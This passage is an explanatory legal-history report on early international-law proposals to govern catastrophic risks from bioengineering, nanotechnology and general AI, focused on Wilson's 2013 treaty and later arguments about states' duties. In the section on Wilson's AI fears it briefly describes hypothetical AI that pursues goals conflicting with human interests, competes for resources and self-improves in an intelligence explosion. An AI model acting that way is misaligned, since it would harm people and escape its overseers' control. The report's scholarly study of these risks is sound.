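# International-law proposals for existential risks from emerging technologies before 2015

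## What were lawyers proposing, and which legal tools did they have?

Between about 2000 and 2014, a handful of lawyers and policy scholars argued that states should use international law to guard against technologies that might one day cause a worldwide catastrophe. They wrote about bioengineering (redesigning living things or building new ones), nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and, in a few cases, general AI (artificial intelligence able to do the full range of human intellectual work). These were usually called "emerging technologies", and the forms the writers feared most did not yet exist. Their proposals ranged from a worldwide ban on nanotechnology to a treaty that would at first require states to do little more than share information.

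The fullest proposal was Grant Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, published in the Virginia Environmental Law Journal in 2013. Wilson, a law graduate at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American research group, outlined a single treaty covering bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. He argued that all three pose global catastrophic or existential risks, that existing international rules either don't cover those risks or do too little about them, and that a treaty based on precaution could reduce them to an acceptable level. A reader could accept that an engineered virus could kill millions and still doubt that a treaty would prevent it.

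### Two kinds of risk

Wilson took his vocabulary from a 2008 essay collection edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. They used "global catastrophic risk" to mean a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, and defined "serious" only roughly. According to the *Global Catastrophic Risks* page of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, an event that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, would not qualify. An event that killed 10 million people or did $10 trillion of damage, such as an influenza pandemic, would qualify even if some region of the world escaped unharmed. The editors saw no need yet to set a precise threshold between these figures.

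An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent and severe damage to humanity's future. Wilson required the harm to be global, fatal and lasting enough to affect later generations. He counted the 1918 influenza and the two world wars as global catastrophes. None was existential, because humanity recovered. The difference matters to lawyers because governments often write safety rules in response to accidents, and nobody would be left to write them after an extinction.

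Later writers have used a higher threshold. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, count a risk as globally catastrophic only if it could plausibly kill a tenth of the world's population. That is about 800 million people today, eighty times Wilson's threshold.

Nobody could say with much authority how likely such events were. Wilson called the chances relatively low in his abstract. A few pages later, he cited a magazine review of a book by the scientist Martin Rees, who put the chance of human extinction before the 22nd century at fifty percent. Wilson was firmer about timing. He thought that only bioengineering posed an immediate danger and that the dangers of nanotechnology and AI would come later. His main example of the immediate danger was the H5N1 bird flu virus, which scientists altered in 2011 so that it spread easily among ferrets.

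### Joy's essay and the proposals that followed

The discussion began outside the law, with "Why the future doesn't need us", an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published in Wired magazine in April 2000. According to the technology news site The Register (2000), Joy's main concern was that advances in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might produce destructive things that copy themselves and spread. *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* (Howard, 2002) quotes at length his argument that individuals or small groups could soon cause destruction that had once required a state and rare materials. Joy saw only one realistic answer, relinquishment, which means giving up a technology or the research that leads to it.

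Joy drafted no treaty. The main proposals for international rules came over the next thirteen years:

- Sean Howard (2002), a political scientist and the editor of a disarmament journal, sketched two alternative treaties. Both dealt with nanotechnology, and neither with general AI.
- Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester, in *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?* (2006), proposed a treaty that states would fill in over time. All three were law professors at Arizona State University, and they left general AI out.
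- James Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, called for international agencies with powers of inspection and enforcement. Hughes was a public policy scholar, and he did cover general AI, under the name of "self-willed" machine intelligence.
- Kenneth Abbott (2011), in *An International Framework Agreement on Scientific and Technological Innovation and Regulation*, extended the 2006 idea to emerging technologies at large. This was again a lawyer's proposal. His list of leading examples includes robotics and applied cognitive science but not general AI.
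- Wilson (2013), whose training was in international environmental law, covered bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, including AI far beyond human level.

The literature was small and mostly concerned biology and nanotechnology. Two of the five proposals dealt with general AI. One of these was Wilson's, but he reviewed existing treaties only for bioengineering, because he considered it the only one of his three technologies that posed an immediate risk. Rhodes and Kemp later found only a handful of studies on whether international law or the United Nations was fit to deal with catastrophic risks of any kind.

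Joy's remedy won little support among these authors. Hughes shared his fears but thought that states would never agree to give up technologies with so many peaceful uses. According to Hughes, Joy's essay had little effect on policy but strengthened the campaigns against nanotechnology and biotechnology. Joy later moved some way towards supporting rules. In 2005 he and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who usually disagreed with him on these questions, objected in the New York Times to the online publication of the 1918 influenza genome. They asked for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such releases.

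### How states make law for one another

The lawyers looked beyond national law partly because a dangerous organism made in one country can harm every other. They also doubted that governments would regulate their own industries firmly enough. Abbott described the competition between governments as a prisoner's dilemma. Every country would be safer if all regulated a risky technology, but each can win business and prestige by regulating less than its rivals.

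The world has no legislature that could pass a statute on nanotechnology, and no global counterpart of the US Food and Drug Administration that could keep a product off the market. International courts are also weak, because a judgment of the International Court of Justice binds only the states in that case. Abbott noted that few if any international organisations can issue binding rules for a company or a researcher. In practice, an international rule binds a laboratory when the country's government has written it into national law. That leaves two traditional ways of making international law, treaties and custom.

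A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it. "Convention" is another word for a treaty, usually one open to many states. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. Usually, negotiators settle a text, governments sign it, and each government then decides whether to ratify it, which means accepting it as binding. The treaty enters into force when enough governments have ratified it.

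Making a treaty takes time. States concluded the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, even though it largely wrote down rules that states already followed. Amending a treaty can be just as hard. Unless the text provides otherwise, all the parties must consent to an amendment, which is awkward when the rules cover a technology that changes every year.

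Governments can also decline to join a treaty. Wilson made this point to Baum in *Meet The Team Tuesdays*, an interview series that the director of Wilson's institute ran on its website. He noted that the United States had not ratified the Law of the Sea Convention, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change or the statute of the International Criminal Court. He mistakenly included the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, which the United States ratified in 1975. Hughes made a related mistake when he wrote that the United States withdrew from that convention in 2001. It rejected a draft agreement on inspections that year but remained a party to the convention.

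Customary international law consists of rules that bind states, even without a signed treaty, because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, treats general practice and acceptance as law as two separate elements. Diplomatic immunity, for example, became customary law because governments had long refrained from prosecuting one another's envoys and believed they were obliged to. Abbott thought custom worked best for simple rules like this about what states themselves do, and he noted that it has usually developed slowly. Custom could hardly supply a specific rule for self-copying machines, because nobody had built them and there was no state practice. An older, more general duty, such as a state's duty not to let its territory be a source of harm to others, might still apply.

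### Framework conventions, soft law, verification and enforcement

Several of these authors borrowed the framework convention, a tool environmental lawyers were already using. This kind of treaty lets states start sooner by setting aims and institutions first and leaving the detailed duties to later agreements, known as protocols. The standard example is the 1985 convention to protect the ozone layer, which contained few concrete commitments. Two years later, states added the Montreal Protocol, with specific obligations on the chemicals that destroy ozone, many of them then common in refrigerators and spray cans.

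Abbott and colleagues favoured a framework convention because governments could agree to it before they were sure a hazard existed. A government that is unsure will not accept burdensome limits, but it may well agree to fund research, report what it is doing and help set up a body that can add rules later, more easily than through a fresh negotiation. The UN climate convention followed this pattern. Negotiators finished it in eighteen months, 154 countries signed it in 1992, and it was in force by 1994, which is quick for a treaty of that size, but that speed meant leaving out any binding obligation to cut greenhouse gases. Abbott and colleagues accepted that a bare framework can have little effect on behaviour in the short term, and they relied on later protocols to strengthen it.

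Soft law requires even less commitment. It consists of guidelines, codes and declarations that carry an expectation of compliance but no legal duty. For example, the Codex Alimentarius, a joint venture of the UN's food and health agencies, publishes voluntary safety guidelines for the food trade. Soft law needs no ratification, so it can be adopted quickly and changed easily. It can also develop into binding law. Abbott and colleagues described a route in which states start with non-binding documents and turn them into a treaty once enough governments have accepted the contents.

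Verification lets the parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it, which makes both binding and non-binding commitments more useful. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check whether countries are using nuclear power as a cover for building weapons. Chemical weapons also have an inspectorate, in an organisation with around 500 staff. The Biological Weapons Convention was the closest existing arms treaty for bioengineering, the technology that Wilson considered most urgent. But Rhodes and Kemp describe it as having a support unit of three people and no verification system, so it had no way to catch a state that cheated.

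International law often does little to enforce its rules against states, firms or people found to have broken them. Trade is the main exception. When the European Union (EU) restricted genetically modified crops, the United States and other exporting countries challenged the restrictions at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has its own procedure for settling disputes, and won a decision against the EU. In 2008, as Abbott recounts, the United States asked the WTO for permission to impose trade sanctions because the EU had not complied. The two sides then suspended arbitration over the sanctions to give the EU more time.

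Wilson had this procedure in mind when he answered Baum's main criticism of the paper, which was that it did not address how to make nations comply with a treaty they had strong reasons to ignore. He conceded the difficulty, but said a treaty works better if its obligations are specific and if breaking them is costly, as it is under the WTO's rules but was not under the Kyoto Protocol. He added that getting every country to sign would probably take massive public pressure, and perhaps a visibly approaching catastrophe.

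## Were states already obliged to prevent a technological catastrophe?

All of these proposals assumed that existing international law left a gap. If states already had to prevent a technological catastrophe, a new treaty would be less urgent, and lawyers could concentrate on getting governments to comply with existing law. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states have a legal obligation to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, although no treaty mentions it. Wilson (2013) had looked for binding rules mainly in the treaties on biology and found little that would help.

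### The treaties on biology

Wilson began with the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty on conserving species and ecosystems. Article 8(g) requires each party, as far as possible, to "regulate, manage or control" the risks of using and releasing living modified organisms. The convention doesn't define these organisms, so he borrowed a definition from its later protocol, which covers any living thing with a new combination of genetic material made by modern biotechnology. That definition includes engineered viruses. He thought that working on such a virus in a laboratory counts as a "use", even if the virus is never released. A government that failed to regulate its private laboratories properly could therefore be in breach.

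He passed over a difficulty with Article 8(g), which concerns organisms likely to damage the environment in ways that affect biodiversity and mentions human health only as an additional consideration. Altered bird flu would probably qualify because it also threatens birds, but a virus that harmed only people would be a harder case.

Wilson criticized the duty as empty because Article 8(g) contains no rules on laboratory safety, staff training or monitoring, so a government can choose almost any measures. The convention also has no enforcement mechanism, and the United States, which has some of the world's most advanced laboratories, never joined it.

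The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 adds detail to the convention, mostly about trade, and its main procedures apply to shipments of modified organisms between countries. Wilson went further and argued that nearly all of the protocol is limited to cross-border activity. He quoted Article 4 as applying to the "transboundary" development, handling, transport, use, transfer and release of modified organisms, and he read "transboundary" as modifying every item in the list. He seems to have conflated Article 4 with Article 2, which contains the list but not the word "transboundary". In Article 2, parties undertake to carry out all these activities in a way that prevents or reduces risks to biodiversity. The protocol therefore covers more domestic laboratory work than he allowed, but the obligation is still weak because Article 2 is about as vague as Article 8(g).

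His other, stronger criticism concerned how the protocol decides which risks are acceptable. Experts assess how likely an organism is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, then recommend whether the risk is acceptable or manageable. The government makes the decision. Guidance from the protocol's own expert group leaves the acceptable level of risk to each country and notes that the decision is typically political. Countries have decided very differently about genetically modified crops, which farmers grow widely in the United States, Canada and Argentina but which Europe and Japan have resisted. With a contagious virus, one lenient government could expose everyone else.

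If an organism does escape across a border, Article 17 requires the country it came from to notify the states that may be affected. A supplementary agreement of 2010 covers liability for the damage. Forty states had to join before it could take effect. Only two had joined when Wilson wrote, and it did not take effect until 2018. Wilson objected that both measures come too late. The supplementary agreement also requires action before damage occurs, but only where damage is significantly likely, and Wilson considered global catastrophes unlikely.

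The Biological Weapons Convention is stricter, but its prohibitions depend on purpose. Article I forbids states to develop or keep biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The scientists who altered bird flu in 2011 could offer one, since their defenders argued that the work would help prepare a remedy if the virus mutated naturally. Article III forbids states to help anyone acquire biological weapons, and Wilson thought it might even apply to a government that let researchers publish dangerous methods. But Article X protects the exchange of materials and information for peaceful ends. None of these articles deals with accidents. The parties called on one another to secure their laboratories in 2006 and to adopt voluntary safety standards in 2011, but neither call was binding.

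Wilson also counted heritable changes to human genes as a catastrophic risk. He found a clear ban in Article 13 of the Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, which prohibits any intervention intended to alter the genes of a person's descendants. The official commentary mentions danger to the human species. However, the ban is regional, and he counted only 29 of the Council's 47 members as signatories. As a global alternative, he considered the political theorist Francis Fukuyama's suggestion that re-engineering humanity could be a crime against humanity. He rejected it because the statute of the International Criminal Court requires an attack directed against a civilian population, and a scientist trying to improve people's bodies is not attacking them.

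His survey has at least one serious omission, UN Security Council Resolution 1540. Adopted in 2004, it obliges every state, whatever treaties it has joined, to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of private groups and to control the related materials. It therefore bears directly on the amateur or terrorist virus-maker he feared. But because the resolution is about weapons, it would do little to prevent an accident at a well-meaning laboratory with a faulty air filter. His finding of a gap still holds for accidents, which he and others considered at least as worrying as attacks.

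### Were nanoscale weapons already illegal?

Wilson described nanotechnology and AI, in half a sentence, as "essentially unregulated" in international law. The claim needed more discussion for nanotechnology, because Robert Pinson had asked in the Berkeley Journal of International Law in 2004 whether the conventions on biological and chemical weapons already prohibited it. Wilson cited Pinson's article, but only for the danger that partial regulation would leave "rogue states" with a monopoly.

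Evan Wallach, a US trade judge, gave the question its most detailed treatment in *A Tiny Problem with Huge Implications* (2009). He started from a scenario that a US Army policy institute had published in 2005. Attackers throw canisters at a column of soldiers in a city. The soldiers twitch, salivate and die as if from nerve gas, but their chemical detectors stay silent and the antidotes don't work. The canisters hold engineered material that acts on the body like a nerve agent but isn't one of the agents the treaties cover. The institute recommended finding out whether such "nanomachines" would count as chemical weapons.

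Wallach thought it was clear that a banned chemical is still banned when someone makes it into nanoparticles, and that the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also covers tiny carriers built to deliver it to particular cells. He was unsure whether the convention covers what he called "nanomimics", devices that would have the effects of a poison without being one. It defines a toxic chemical by its chemical action on living processes, so a machine that entered a cell and disrupted it by other means might fall outside that definition.

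To close the loophole, Wallach turned to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, concluded after the gas attacks of the First World War. It bans the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention refers back to it. Wallach considered this argument extremely strong and wrote that a lawyer would have to read the law in bad faith, or close to it, to conclude that the treaties did not cover nanomimics. But the argument depends on what governments meant by "analogous" in the 1920s, and the records are patchy and contradictory. At a conference in 1922, for instance, the former US Secretary of State Elihu Root told delegates that the American draft borrowed its wording from the Treaty of Versailles. That was roughly true, but other peace treaties of the time used different words, and Wallach thought the differences vital. He advised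 amending the Chemical Weapons Convention to remove the doubt.

Treating these devices as chemical weapons had a practical attraction. The physicist Mark Gubrud had pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention has a strong inspection system, including challenge inspections, which one state can demand at a suspected site in another. *Nanoweapons = chemical weapons?*, a short post from the Foresight Institute, a group that promotes nanotechnology, asked whether classing nanoweapons as rather large chemicals would be easier than getting states to adopt a new treaty. The question was still open when Article 36 (2020), a British organisation that works on weapons law, urged governments to cooperate with the bodies responsible for both conventions so that the appropriate one would cover nanomaterials.

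Even if Wallach was right, his argument fills only a small part of the gap, because the 1925 wording concerns use in war. It would not stop a company from building self-copying machines for a useful purpose and losing control of them, which was closer to what Joy feared.

Hardly any legal text addressed general AI. In 2007, Hughes found only intellectual property rules and some export controls, neither of which was meant to keep a dangerous machine under control. Any duties states had concerning AI would have to come from the general rules that apply to everything a state does or allows.

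### The duty not to harm other states

The most promising of these is the duty not to harm other states, known as the no-harm rule. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal applied it to a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes had damaged land across the border in Washington state. The International Court of Justice applied a similar idea outside environmental law in 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. It held Albania responsible because the country must have known about the mines and had given no warning. In both cases the harm had already happened. The Trail tribunal also required clear and convincing evidence of harm, which nobody can supply for a catastrophe that has never occurred.

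Modern courts treat prevention as a matter of due diligence. A state must make reasonable efforts to stop activities under its control from seriously harming others, but it does not have to guarantee that no harm will follow. Besides passing laws, it must exercise what the International Court of Justice calls "a certain level of vigilance" in enforcing them.

Under the precautionary principle, governments may, should or must take protective measures before a danger is scientifically certain. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised on the duties of states that sponsor companies to mine the deep seabed. It held that the duty of due diligence applies even where the scientific evidence is insufficient, provided there are "plausible indications of potential risks", and that a state breaches this duty if it disregards such indications.

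The Chamber was more careful about whether precaution had become customary law. It saw only a trend in that direction. Other authorities, several of which Druzin and colleagues report in their footnotes, disagree about how far the trend has gone:

- In 1997 the lawyers Owen McIntyre and Thomas Mosedale argued that the principle had already become custom.
- In 2006 a WTO panel, ruling on the European restrictions on genetically modified crops, noted that no international court had yet given an authoritative decision recognising it as a general or customary rule.
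- In 2007 the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who reads the principle as requiring action, concluded that in general international law it applies only to the environment.
- In 2010 the International Court of Justice accepted that precaution could help to interpret a river treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, but refused to infer that whoever runs a risky activity must prove it safe.

Advocates of regulation may not have to prove that precaution is custom in its own right. States already have an accepted duty of due diligence, and if precaution is part of that duty, as the Chamber held for seabed mining, a state may have to act on uncertain evidence. This argument is narrower, because it applies only where a state already has a duty to prevent the particular kind of harm.

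### Must states already regulate AI?

Druzin and colleagues use both routes and then add human rights law. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many experts warn that AI could cause human extinction, others dispute it, and nobody can establish the probability.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law. It started with the environment but has spread to public health and hazardous technologies, so it applies to AI.
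3. The principle requires states to act against a grave and uncertain threat, and does more than permit them to.
4. The right to life gives that obligation a definite legal home. Governments must protect people from threats to life, including those created by private companies, and must therefore regulate AI.

To show that the precautionary principle has spread beyond the environment, they cite treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and a WTO agreement that lets governments provisionally restrict food imports when the evidence is incomplete. They add that the 1992 Rio Declaration, the best-known source of the principle, puts human beings at the centre of its concerns. These examples show that states have accepted precaution in several fields, but they are weaker evidence of a general principle, because states wrote it into those agreements one at a time and the WTO rule only allows governments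 to act.

The paper's argument for an obligation is better supported where it ties precaution to due diligence. Besides the seabed opinion, the paper cites *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), in which the European Court of Human Rights relied partly on precaution. The court found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to assess industrial risks seriously and to inform the public.

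Druzin and colleagues turn to the right to life partly because human rights law has committees and courts that can hear complaints, whereas it would be hard to find a tribunal with jurisdiction over precaution as such. The degree of danger that these bodies require is an obstacle. In a 1998 case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life. Druzin and colleagues prefer the standard in a general comment on the right to life, where the UN Human Rights Committee refers to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and expressly endorses precaution on environmental matters. From this standard they infer a duty to assess the risks of AI and to set up a system of licensing and supervision. They take the content of that duty from a European judgment about mudslides in Russia.

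One of their examples weakens their argument. They cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which Torres Strait islanders complained about rising seas, to show that the Committee will consider threats ten to fifteen years away. The Committee did consider the threat, but the majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. The islanders won on other grounds. If a decade was too long for a danger as well understood as sea-level rise, a complaint about future superintelligence would be unlikely to succeed.

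In 2008 the German scientist Otto Rössler invoked the right to life in asking the European Court of Human Rights to halt the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that he feared could destroy the Earth. According to Wilson, the Court refused the emergency request in a brief email without giving reasons. Most physicists thought the fear baseless, so the case suggests that judges are reluctant to intervene on the basis of a minority scientific opinion, but it is little guide to how they would treat a warning that many leading researchers share.

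A more important test came on 23 July 2025, a few months after the article appeared, when the International Court of Justice gave its advisory opinion on climate change, a danger that also crosses every border and arises largely from private business. The opinion does not bind states as a judgment would, but it carries great weight. The judges were unanimous, for only the fifth time in an advisory opinion by the American Society of International Law's count.

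Much of what the Court said helps the argument about AI. It held that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm applies to the climate, and that the relevant duties extend to what states allow private actors under their jurisdiction to do. It found that the duty to cooperate in protecting the environment is also customary, and it counted human rights law among the most directly relevant rules. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* adds that states owe the duty of prevention to the international community as a whole. If the same were true of AI, a country with no AI industry could object to another country's negligence before suffering any damage itself.

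The opinion offers much less support for a duty of precaution. The International Court of Justice grouped precaution with sustainable development and equity as "guiding principles" for interpreting and applying the more directly relevant rules. The Court expressly declared the duty to cooperate customary, but in that passage it did not say the same of precaution. A guiding principle can still raise the standard of care that due diligence demands, so the narrower argument from due diligence remains available. But the claim that precaution by itself obliges states to regulate AI looks weaker than it did when Druzin and colleagues made it.

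The scientific evidence also differs. The Court could rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports conclude that human activities have "unequivocally" caused global warming. The Court also observed that when a state's obligations arose may depend on when scientists sufficiently understood the causes and effects. Druzin and colleagues themselves class extinction by AI among the risks whose existence scientists dispute.

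The strongest objection to their case is that the rulings they use to turn precaution into a duty mostly concern familiar dangers, such as pollution, floods or unsafe products, where the doubt was about how much harm would follow or when. To apply precaution to AI, a court would have to extend it to a new field and accept a danger that some experts deny altogether. The authors could answer that "plausible indications" is a low standard. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That is a reasonable basis for saying that governments must investigate the danger and keep it under review, but a duty to hold back development is much harder to justify on that basis.

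Druzin and colleagues leave open what form the regulation should take. One government could commission a study, pass a mild licensing law and claim to have met its obligation, while another did something quite different and claimed the same. Wilson criticised the biology treaties for much the same reason. States may well have a general duty to take care over catastrophic technologies, but the gap he identified would remain, because the duty contains no common standard that a laboratory or an AI developer would have to meet.

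Relying on human rights law also gives people less access to judges than it first appears to. China has signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty that protects the right to life. The United States has ratified it but has not accepted the procedure for individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee. Even if customary law obliges both countries to protect life, a person worried about an AI laboratory in California or Beijing could not complain to the committee about either government.

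## What would the 2013 treaty proposal covering general AI have required?

Wilson's proposed treaty fully covered general AI, and its expert body could have licensed or banned an AI project. He argued at length that bioengineering was dangerous, that the law left a gap and that a precautionary treaty could fill it. For AI, he spent about three pages on the danger and half a sentence on the legal gap, and he relied mostly on institutions designed with biology laboratories in mind.

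### What Wilson feared from AI

Wilson considered the AI of his day nowhere near capable of causing a catastrophe. His examples of progress included a robot comedian that adjusted its routine to the audience, a Google car that had driven itself 140,000 miles, and the IBM computers that had beaten champions at chess and at the quiz show Jeopardy.

The danger would come if people built a machine more intelligent than themselves. That machine could design a better one, and so on, until the process produced an intelligence Wilson described as nearly godlike. It might think a million times faster than a human brain and rewrite its own code. The British mathematician I. J. Good had described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and later writers called it the Singularity.

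Wilson took much of this from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Wilson relied on Ray Kurzweil for dates. Kurzweil expected computers to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s and the Singularity to arrive by 2045. Wilson gave one sentence to the biologist Dennis Bray, who disagreed and thought the biochemistry of the human body far superior to any programmable mind.

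AI was not Wilson's field, and he made mistakes about it. He wrote that Peter Thiel, the former head of PayPal, had established the Singularity Institute. When Wilson's own institute, GCRI, announced the paper, a reader named Luke objected that Thiel had not established the Singularity Institute, and that it neither taught students nor developed AI. Wilson replied that he had corrected all versions, but the preprint on GCRI's website still has the old description.

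He still listed a broad range of dangers. Some developers might ignore the principles of "Friendly AI", the idea of building moral values into a machine from the start. A machine might not work as its designers intended, or might pursue a goal that seemed benevolent but conflicted with human interests. It might compete with people for scarce resources. Errors or viruses might disable computers controlling nuclear weapons or transport. Humans might also choose to end their biological existence by transferring themselves to machines.

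From this Wilson concluded that AI clearly posed a catastrophic risk, even if the chance of the catastrophe was "enormously low". His test considers only how bad the outcome would be, so any technology that could conceivably cause extinction qualifies, and he discussed the Large Hadron Collider in the same terms. A treaty this broad needs somebody to decide which projects deserve attention, and he gave that job to experts.

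Wilson also differed from one of his main sources on the remedy. In a chapter that Wilson cites on the dangers of AI, Yudkowsky (2008) warned that plans requiring majority political support take a lot of time and effort and may still fail. He thought a plan that a smaller, well-funded group could carry out was ordinarily more plausible. Wilson proposed a worldwide treaty, which is very far from such a plan, but did not respond to this argument.

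### Why one treaty?

Much of Wilson's case for a single treaty is an argument for worldwide rules. He worried that a catastrophe would cross borders and that researchers would move to wherever the rules were weakest. His example was Richard Seed, an American physicist who wanted to be the first to clone a human being and threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned cloning. Like Abbott, Wilson expected uneven rules to penalise careful countries. He added that the winner of a race to develop AI might be the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed, a warning he took from the Singularity Institute.

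Three separate worldwide treaties would address those concerns equally well, so Wilson needed other arguments for a single treaty. His main one was that the technologies would merge. He described a weapon in which a nanoparticle carries a lethal engineered organism and releases it when it detects certain genetic traits in a person's DNA. He also thought advanced AI might invent new forms of the other two technologies. A regulator responsible for only one field could overlook such combinations or lose time arguing over who should handle them.

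Wilson also thought scientists would discover dangers nobody had yet imagined, and he wanted a treaty that could cover them without a new negotiation. In *Emerging Technologies*, a popular version of the argument, Wilson (2012) added a candidate of his own, geoengineering, which means altering the Earth's environment to counter climate change. Baum favoured a single regime for a more practical reason. Wilson and Baum (2013) explained in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* that different technologies raise many of the same policy problems, which a streamlined system could handle together.

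Covering engineered viruses and AI in one treaty has a drawback that Wilson did not discuss. He wrote that engineered viruses were already dangerous and that superhuman AI seemed a long way off. Governments that wanted rules for viruses would first have to agree on a text that also covered AI, about which experts disagreed far more. Wilson considered amending the existing treaties on biology but rejected the idea because states would have to change them radically. He did not consider a new treaty on bioengineering alone, which might have been quicker to negotiate.

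### A regulator for the world

Wilson's treaty would have centred on a body of experts with "general regulatory authority" in every state that joined. He modelled it on the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which writes and enforces detailed regulations under statutes passed by Congress. The treaty would take the place of the statute. The experts could require permits, restrict the design of products, ban a technology, demand reports from whole industries and set safety rules for laboratories. They could also require anyone planning certain activities to submit a statement of the likely effects on the environment, human health and society.

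These are extraordinary powers for an international body. The EPA regulates firms in only one country, and Abbott had pointed out that few if any international organisations can bind a company or a researcher at all. Wilson never quite settled whether his experts would give orders to companies directly or tell governments what to order. The law review article often suggests that they would order companies directly. The popular article describes something closer to an ordinary treaty, in which each country would pass its own laws on matters such as laboratory safety, dangerous publications and the sale of DNA synthesisers, and an international body would monitor its progress.

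The body would consist of scientists, lawyers, government officials and representatives of civil society, with a fair geographical spread. Wilson wanted to require special qualifications in at least one of the three technologies. The officials would also need a good understanding of different legal systems. He wanted to include civil society because its representatives could tell the others what level of risk the public would accept, which technical knowledge can't determine.

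He did not say how many experts there would be, who would appoint them or how they would vote. Those details would determine who held the power. If governments chose the members, countries with large AI industries would have a strong incentive to appoint people who favoured light regulation.

The experts would run the system from day to day, but states could override a decision by a simple or two-thirds majority. If the experts banned a project, the government concerned would have to persuade at least half of the parties to lift the ban. In the popular article, Wilson wrote that countries "would want to have veto power" over the experts. If he meant a veto for each country, the scheme would be much weaker, because any government could protect its own laboratories.

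### Could a majority bind everyone?

Wilson proposed an equally strong rule for changing the treaty. The experts would draft a resolution, and once a simple or two-thirds majority of the parties agreed to it, it would bind all of them, including those that had voted against it. This procedure could change the rules for a technology already covered or bring a new technology under the treaty. If all 193 members of the United Nations had joined, a simple majority would have been 97 states and a two-thirds majority 129. Either way, countries with no AI industry could have outvoted the few able to build advanced AI.

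The law of treaties allows this, because states can agree in advance to accept majority decisions, but getting them to agree is difficult. Wilson's precedent was Article 2.9 of the Montreal Protocol on ozone, which lets a two-thirds majority reduce the permitted production or consumption of "controlled substances". He described that power correctly, but it is narrower than the one he wanted.

The current text of Article 2.9 of the Montreal Protocol, published by the United Nations Environment Programme in *Article 2*, lets the parties tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already lists. They must base the decision on a scientific assessment and make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of the parties voting can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries operating under special terms and a majority of the other parties. The decision,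 called an adjustment, binds all parties and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. According to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, adjustments agreed in Copenhagen in November 1992 became binding on all parties the following September.

Adding a chemical to the lists is harder. Article 2.10 refers the parties to the parent convention's amendment procedure, which UNEP's *Article 9* sets out. Two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt an amendment to the protocol, but it normally takes effect only when two-thirds of all the protocol's parties have ratified it. It then binds only the states that have accepted it.

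The original protocol gave Wilson's argument more support. In UNEP's copy of the 1987 text, Article 2.10 has an extra sentence under which decisions to add substances "shall become effective" once two-thirds of the parties voting have accepted them. It is unclear how that sentence fitted with the same article's reference to the convention, which requires ratification. The parties had removed the sentence by the time Wilson wrote, so the protocol no longer offered even this support for adding new items by majority vote.

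The amendment procedure has been slow enough to trouble the parties. UNEP's *Decision II/16* shows that in 1990 they recommended a review of the convention to speed up the amendment procedure. Seven years later, many parties had still not ratified the amendments made in London and Copenhagen, according to UNEP's *Decision IX/10*. States also used the procedure for the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate, as the text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) confirms. In August 2026, almost ten years after the amendment was adopted, Madagascar became the 174th country to ratify it, as the IIR, an international refrigeration institute, reported in *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026).

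If Wilson's treaty had followed the ozone protocol faithfully, a majority could have tightened existing limits on AI but could not have forced any state to accept rules on geoengineering. Even tightening the limits on AI would have been awkward, because the protocol restricts measured quantities of named chemicals and Wilson proposed no comparable quantity for AI. Voting to replace a permit system with a ban on self-improving machines would have been more like adding a new chemical to the protocol than lowering the limit on one already listed.

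He also left out safeguards that probably made majority voting easier for governments to accept. In 1987 the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so states with little at stake could not outvote the main users. An equivalent for AI might have weighted votes by each country's share of AI research. That would have made the rule more attractive to the United States, but would also have given it and a few other countries something close to a veto.

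### Rules for scientists, and a voice for the public

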